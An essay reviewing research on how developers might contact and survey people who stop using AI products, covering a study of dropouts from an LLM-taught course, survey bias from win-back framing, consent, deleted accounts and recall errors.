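In *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) contacted people who seemed to be abandoning an AI product. The product was a Chinese university's course about AI, taught through conversations with a simulated teacher, assistants and classmates. Of 186 students in the first semester, 76 (41%) did not finish, and 34 of those completed no chapters. Students who finished more chapters had generally written more and longer messages. Their field of study, sex and self-reported motivation did little to predict how many chapters they finished.

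In the next semester, the researchers used students' messages to predict who would drop out. On day 65, a language model wrote each at-risk student a personal email that referred to something from earlier lessons, to rekindle their interest. There were 14 logins in the three days up to the emails and 25 in the three days after.

Eight of the 17 students who logged in afterwards had received an email. They had been away for an average of 53 days, so the emails may well have brought some of them back. But the researchers didn't withhold emails from a random group of at-risk students, so nobody knows how many would have returned anyway. The researchers recommend a larger controlled trial.

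The emails also included no question about why students had stopped. If the AI teacher had confused someone with a wrong explanation, a cheerful reminder might have brought her back to the course without anyone learning of the mistake. Unlike a campaign to win people back, which succeeds when they return, outreach succeeds when it reveals what happened to them, including those who never want to see the product again.

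Trying to win people back while asking why they left can spoil the answers. When health workers asked the Zambian patients who had stopped treatment what it would take for them to return, 44.6% said they meant to come back even if nothing changed. The interviews were also a chance to encourage patients to return, and Sikazwe and colleagues suspect that some said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. The order of questions can also work as marketing. In a field experiment described in *Mere Measurement Plus*, customers whose survey began by asking what had gone well spent 8.25% more over the following year than customers whose survey did not. That question is a bad way to open a survey about harm, even if it increases sales.

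### Little is known about former users of AI products

A brief search found no randomised follow-up of people who had stopped using an AI product. The closest studies either reach former users in other ways or mix them with people who were never users.

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 51% said they never used chatbots. Of those, 76% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason. The published results don't separate people who had tried a chatbot and got bad answers from people who had never opened one. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026), a study of university students, emphasizes this distinction because only people who have used a product can judge it from experience.

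*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) covers people who left. Some teenagers wrote that they had quit Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after realising how much of their lives it had taken up. Others said they quit because of its bugs and strict filters. These posts reveal harms that a developer might not think to ask about, but they can't show how common each reason is among people who left silently, because they come only from teenagers who chose to speak in public.

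### Consent, distress and memory

People who have closed their accounts may not want to hear from the developer again. The developer could ask users at sign-up whether it may contact them once after they leave. That respects their wishes, but those who agree may not be typical of everyone who leaves. The message also has to be discreet, because an email that mentions benefits, debt or an illness could expose a private conversation to anyone who shares the inbox.

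The developer can't contact some leavers because they never gave an address or because it has deleted the address. Suppose 2,060 of the assistant's 20,600 leavers had asked the developer to delete their data, including 300 of the 1,200 who were harmed. If everyone else answered a survey truthfully, it would find 900 harmed people among 18,540, or 4.9%. The developer should keep a count of the deleted accounts. It could then report that the assistant had harmed between 900 and 2,960 leavers, instead of presenting 4.9% as the rate for all of them.

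Questions about harm can be upsetting, and some people may be unable to answer them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, and the researchers wrote a separate questionnaire for parents, partners and others reporting on someone else's behalf. It asks, for example, whether the person said the AI was conscious and whether they cut themselves off from other people. Relatives may notice harm that the user denies. But a developer can't write to a random sample of users' relatives without revealing that those users had used its chatbot. For products that people use in a crisis, a trained interviewer would be safer than an automated form. If the benefits assistant's developer learns that someone is still following wrong advice, it should correct the advice, even if that affects the results of a later survey.

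People also forget, or remember an event but not when it happened. When Dutz and colleagues compared answers from the Norwegian survey with official records, 98% matched on whether the person had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown began. But applying for benefits was a major event from the previous few weeks, while a former chatbot user may have to recall one answer among dozens, months later.

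Asking sooner would help her remember, but the benefits office might not yet have discovered the overpayment. The developer could ask a random half of its sample after one month and the other half after six. A higher rate of harm in the six-month group could mean that consequences had taken time to appear, while a lower rate could mean that people had forgotten or that those who were harmed had become harder to reach.
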